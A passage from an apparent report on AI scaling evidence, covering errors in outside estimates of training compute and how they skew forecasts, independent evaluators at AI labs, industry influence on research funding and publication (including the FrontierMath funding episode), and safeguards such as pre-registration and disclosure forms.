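One outside estimate, Vladimir Nesov's for the Claude Opus 4 series, shows how such errors arise. In a reply to that comment, he revised an earlier guess that rested partly on Anthropic's prices. A price per token and an assumed profit margin suggest how much compute each token takes, and so how many parameters the model uses. The table shows the inputs before and after the revision. The token counts and compute follow from the first two rows.

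| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0e26 | 7.3e25 |

The estimate fell by a factor of four, although neither input changed by more than a factor of two. When the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a twofold error in that count produces a fourfold error in the estimate. Nesov chose the new inputs to fit Anthropic's statement, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic didn't name any models, and Nesov thinks the larger Fable and Mythos models may well have used more than 1e26 FLOP.

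Outsiders who overestimate compute growth will underestimate algorithmic progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a capability gain of 0.55 a year corresponds to a 26-fold annual increase in training compute. If compute grew 4.3-fold a year, better algorithms and data must account for the remaining factor of about 6, or more if compute grew more slowly.

Suppose an analyst draws a trend through two models released three years apart. The analyst has the right figure for the older model, but the estimate for the newer one, 3e26 FLOP, is too high. The table shows the true values for different sizes of error. The last column extends the true trend for another three years.

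| Newest model overestimated by | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Compute in three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.3 times | 6.1 times | 2.4e28 |
| 2 times | 3.4 | 7.7 | 6.0e27 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | 9.7 | 1.5e27 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 13 | 2.4e26 |

A fourfold overestimate makes the forecast 16 times too high, because it raises both the starting point and the slope. One bad estimate has less effect when the fit includes more models. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the levels are wrong but the growth rates are right. Kaplan's statement covers only 2026 models, so it doesn't show whether the error has grown over time. If the error has grown, algorithmic progress has been faster than public data imply.

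The same mistake makes capability seem to rise less with compute than it does. Suppose a company increases compute 100-fold with one recipe, and capability rises by 0.77 units, as a slope of 0.168 implies. If outsiders think the increase was 400-fold, they will calculate a slope of 0.129 and expect the next 100-fold increase to add only 0.59 units. Ho and colleagues largely avoid this problem because Meta published the training compute of the Llama models they used to estimate the slope.

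Forecasts for regulators also depend on compute estimates. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predict that 103 to 306 models will exceed European law's 1e25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. If analysts overestimate a developer's compute fourfold, and that compute grows 4.3-fold a year, the developer would cross any such threshold about a year later than they expect.

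Anthropic's statement is the best evidence available about its own runs, but outsiders can't check it, and it helps the company argue that regulators shouldn't rely on compute alone. Still, Anthropic probably isn't trying to escape regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has been asking since June for the American threshold to be lowered to 1e25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

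### Outside evaluators with inside access

A company can show confidential data to evaluators without publishing it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that an independent evaluator saw the data, but they can't repeat the analysis.

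Evaluators will need to see how a company produced its loss figures if regulators or other companies start to rely on them. Kaplan warns that a developer could make its pre-training loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers never see that loss, and reinforcement learning could still produce an equally capable model. Someone with only the published figure could not detect the change.

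Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and lists the allocation of compute among the measures they will monitor. To test a scaling law, the evaluators would also need the compute and loss of individual runs, including the small ones behind each forecast. A company could let them publish compute as a fraction of the largest run's, as OpenAI itself did in reporting on GPT-4. Outsiders could then check the shape of the curve without learning the model's size.

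## Whether dependence on industry biases the evidence

Many of the people who could check companies' scaling claims depend on those companies for money, chips, access to models or future jobs. This could bias the evidence in four ways: researchers could be steered toward some questions, unwelcome results could go unpublished, support could come with conditions, and people who hope to work in industry could hold back criticism. Researchers have shown that the ties are common, and there is some evidence of all four mechanisms in AI research. No published study seems to have measured how much these ties change conclusions about scaling.

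### How common the ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched public CVs and websites for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84 percent).

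Funding is unknown for the other 118 professors, so the true share with direct company funding could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of them had it, to 73 percent, if all of them did. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn that these elite universities don't represent academia as a whole.

Other studies count papers instead of people. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that nearly 28 percent of 58,687 papers on language processing had an industry author, as did over a third of those from 2024. In less than 3 percent of all the papers, industry authors had no outside co-authors, so about nine in ten of the industry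 papers were collaborations.

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted only company funding that authors acknowledged. In 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, the share with such funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are lower partly because the study didn't count having an industry co-author as funding. Authors may also forget to mention support, especially free computing time.

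| Acknowledged funding | Papers | Median citations | h-index | h-index divided by papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The last column, which Gnewuch and colleagues describe as the share of papers with high citation rates, exaggerates the companies' lead over public funders. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. By this measure, a publicly funded paper needs 893 citations to count as highly cited, while a company-funded one needs only 570. Medians are a fairer comparison, and the median company-funded paper still has about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one.

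That lead doesn't show that company funding increases citations, because companies may choose to fund researchers who are already well known. Funding type also explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. The paper reports a correlation of 0.133 as explaining 13.3 percent of the variation in citations, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent.

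### Choice of questions

A company can shape a field without asking anyone to change a result. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose methods and interests already suit them. These researchers work honestly, but they get more money, publish more and train more students than colleagues with other interests.

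Companies and universities study different subjects. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that companies concentrated on language, vision, information retrieval and the hardware needed to scale up deep learning, and paid less attention to health and ethics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies working on AI risk focus on testing and aligning models before release and neglect the models' effects in use.

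Computing power strengthens this pattern. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning for their study of the compute divide. They found that a 10 percent rise in compute-related words in an area's abstracts was associated with a fall of about 1.7 percent in the share of papers by purely academic teams. Companies also influence what academics study by deciding what to release. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers on BERT and related models at one major conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

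None of this proves that company influence has distorted the research agenda. Companies naturally study their own products, and many academics used BERT because it was good and free. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found more industry ties than expected in work on users who share misinformation and fewer in work on how platforms operate, but they also can't say whether funding caused the difference.

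Dependence on industry has probably made the coverage of scaling research uneven. Researchers know a lot about how to divide a training budget between model size and data, which every developer needs to know. They know less about whether methods that need much less compute could do as well, which companies that sell chips or cloud computing have less reason to study.

### Selective publication

A company can also mislead readers by publishing only its successes. Suppose it makes ten loss forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 percent. A typical forecast misses by about 0.7 percent. If the company publishes only the best of the ten, readers will usually see an error of less than 0.1 percent. The method would look about eight times as accurate as it is, even though the published result is correct.

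There are credible reports that AI companies hold back research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules placed a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Researchers said the company had held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's models and work on flaws in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

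OpenAI has faced similar complaints. Four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI.

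Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a conflict over a paper on whether language models could be too big. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper was still published, with academic co-authors.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that, in a sample of 94 conference papers that introduced new models, about 81 percent of purely academic teams released their code, compared with an estimated 49 percent of purely industrial ones. The sample is small, so the true difference could be anywhere from slight to very large.

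These cases show that companies control what their researchers publish and sometimes use that control to protect themselves, but none involves a failed scaling forecast. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide their best methods, which biases the public record in the opposite direction from hiding failures. Outsiders might therefore see too few failures and too few breakthroughs, and they can't tell which omission matters more.

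### Conditions on money, chips and model access

Google's TPU Research Cloud is a major source of free computing time for researchers. It offers access to a cluster of more than 1,000 of the company's AI chips. Google's *FAQ* for the programme lists what it expects in return:

- Participants share the research publicly, through papers, code, blog posts or other means.
- They give Google detailed feedback on the programme and the chips.
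- They follow Google's AI Principles and accept its terms and conditions.
- They acknowledge that its privacy policy covers their information.

These conditions are mild. They give Google no right to approve or delay a paper. The first makes it harder to withhold results, although it doesn't oblige anyone to publish every failed run. Participants pay for storage and other cloud services themselves.

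The bigger concern is that access is temporary, so a group that wants more computing time next year has a reason to stay on good terms with Google, regardless of the rules. This could make researchers reluctant to publish an unflattering comparison between Google's chips and a rival's. It is less likely to affect a fitted exponent, since Google gains little from one value over another.

Distributing company credits through a public programme such as NAIRR makes researchers somewhat less dependent on the donor, because reviewers judge the proposals. But the companies help match projects to machines, and they decide what to offer. When the pilot began in 2024, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and Anthropic offered access for ten researchers working on climate change. Credits for using a finished model can't pay for the training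 runs that scaling-law experiments require.

The clearest recent case of restrictive conditions involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the contract barred Epoch AI from revealing this without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before it announced its o3 model that December. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.0 percent for the best earlier model.

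More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the FrontierMath problems, and many didn't know about OpenAI's role. A contractor made this public in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI apologised and explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract had not prevented Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

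There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But OpenAI had access that its competitors lacked, and readers of the first announcement didn't know that. The 50 withheld problems could not have served as a check when OpenAI announced the score, because Epoch AI was still preparing them when it published its explanation in January 2025.

Even a finished set of 50 problems would be a weak check, because a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would usually score between 13 and 37 percent on it. If the model had gained an unfair advantage on the other 250 problems, its scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

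The episode matters for scaling because Epoch AI also produces many of the public estimates of companies' training compute and spending, and Google DeepMind funded Epoch AI's study of algorithmic progress. These ties to industry don't make the estimates wrong. Outsiders can check much of this work, unlike the private FrontierMath problems, because Epoch AI published its data and methods.

### Job prospects

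A doctoral student who hopes to join an AI company may avoid criticising it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Some researchers have roles at a university and an AI company at the same time. OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* lists professors from Carnegie Mellon and Wharton as economists in residence, and doctoral candidates from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard as visiting researchers.

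These figures show that many researchers have a motive for caution, but not that they act on it. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a better test, comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would still miss students who soften a paper years before applying for a job. Outsiders also benefit when people leave companies. Kokotajlo could describe OpenAI's publication practices because he had worked there, and one of the economic researchers who left OpenAI now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

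### What sponsored drug trials suggest

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding changes results, because different sponsors often test the same drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. According to Drug Discovery News, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker paid for the trial than in trials of the same pair without that sponsor.

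The antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by its maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding, according to ScienceBlog. Oostrom found that publication bias explained an important part of the overall effect of funding and that pre-registration might correct it.

Simpler comparisons are less reliable. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85 percent of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50 percent of government-funded ones. But companies ran more late-stage trials, in which researchers already had good reason to think the drug worked. AI companies may likewise get better results because they have more compute and engineers.

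The comparison with medicine fits some scaling studies well. A company that tests a new architecture or optimiser it is promoting is like a drug maker testing its own product. If the company tried 256 combinations of settings for the new design and only four for the old one, the new design could look better even if it wasn't.

The comparison with drug trials fits loss forecasts less well. A drug company can profit from a drug that is less effective than its trials suggest, while a developer that believes its own faulty scaling law wastes its compute. Loss is also easier to measure consistently than a patient's depression. Medicine has many trials of the same drugs, but nobody has repeated the largest scaling experiments under different sponsors, so Oostrom's method can't be applied to them.

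Comparisons with the tobacco industry are weaker still. Court cases exposed the tobacco companies' internal plans to create doubt about the harms of smoking. Abdalla and Abdalla, who use the comparison, say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academia, but they argue that funding can influence it without that intent.

### Reasons to trust company results

The best argument for trusting company forecasts is that companies bet their own money on them. A developer that plans a $176 million training run with the wrong scaling law pays for the mistake, so it has a strong reason to find errors early, probably stronger than an academic who will never train the model.

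But this is only a reason to expect accurate forecasts inside the company. A company can know exactly where its scaling law fails and publish only the cases where it holds. The incentive is also weaker for broad claims about the future. A developer can raise money by telling investors that scaling will produce far more capable models, years before anyone learns whether it was right, and a chipmaker gets paid for the run even if the developer was wrong.

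Companies have also corrected each other. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice on model size from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Their result also implied that DeepMind's own model, Gopher, was about four times too large. This is good evidence that industry funding doesn't prevent researchers from publishing inconvenient results.

That correction was possible because OpenAI had published its method in detail and DeepMind was willing to publish the reply. Both companies now disclose less. If DeepMind did hold back work on OpenAI's flaws, as reported, rivalry is no longer a dependable check. Rivals may also share a mistake or an interest. Every leading developer benefits when investors believe that larger models will be better.

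Donated chips have supported some of the most open work in the field. Marin used Google's TPUs to train models whose data, logs and errors anyone can inspect, and Ai2, which Nvidia supports, releases its models and data. Google's *Researcher Spotlight* lists other public results from donated chips, including open-source tools for reinforcement learning and models for designing proteins. Google chose those examples, but anyone can check the tools.

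A donor's motives matter much less when the evidence is this complete, because a sceptic who suspects that Google influenced Delphi's scaling law can refit it. The donation may still affect which experiments get done, since Google and Nvidia have little reason to pay for a large study of how to train good models without many chips.

### Safeguards

Publishing forecasts in advance is the cheapest protection against selective publication. Oostrom's results support this, as do those of Decker and Ottaviani. In *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (2023), they found that drug trials without pre-registration had a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

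A company that wants to keep its plans secret could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast before the run and reveal the forecast afterwards. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the text. The company would have to reveal every forecast it registered this way, because otherwise it could register ten and show only the best. It would also need to register a forecast for every large run, not just those it felt confident about.

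Releasing all run logs, including those of failed and tuning runs, would let readers check whether a team had worked harder on its own design than on the alternative, which they can't learn from a forecast. An open laboratory could do this with little extra effort. A leading company is unlikely to agree because it would give away valuable methods, but it could show the full logs only to independent evaluators.

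Reporting rules take almost no effort to follow, and voluntary disclosure works badly. Only 15.3 percent of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues examined name the funding agency and its country. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for language-processing research doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences. They recommend a simple statement at submission.

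The social media study found that 49 percent of 295 papers in leading journals had industry ties recent enough to require disclosure, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such ties. These counts are probably too low, because the team could find public records for only 14 percent of the years of company funding that editors listed on their CVs.

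A good disclosure form would cover more than grants. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes free compute and model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models. The paper's answers take only a few lines and disclose that one author works for a bank and that a public grant paid for about $70 of model access. For a scaling study, the form should also cover total GPU-hours, who supplied them, and whether the supplier could see or delay the results.

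Disclosure only warns readers about a conflict. Abdalla and Abdalla favour separating researchers from company money as far as possible. Public funding without company partners would do this, and it is affordable at moderate scale. Ten validation runs at 1e23 FLOP would cost about $1.8 million on rented H100s, and the government could require each team to publish its forecast and logs. The programme would still have to buy chips from companies such as Nvidia, but a company has less influence as a seller that has already been paid than as a donor that may not renew its funding.

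Public funders have preferences too, and many favour applied science over tests of scaling laws. A ban on company partners would remove much of the computing time academics now get, including the chips used for the experiments in Marin's open records. Public money is therefore most useful for experiments that companies have little reason to support, such as repeating a published result or comparing a favoured method with a cheaper one. Researchers on those projects may still be influenced by the hope of working for the companies later, and long-term academic posts would reduce that influence more than extra chips would.
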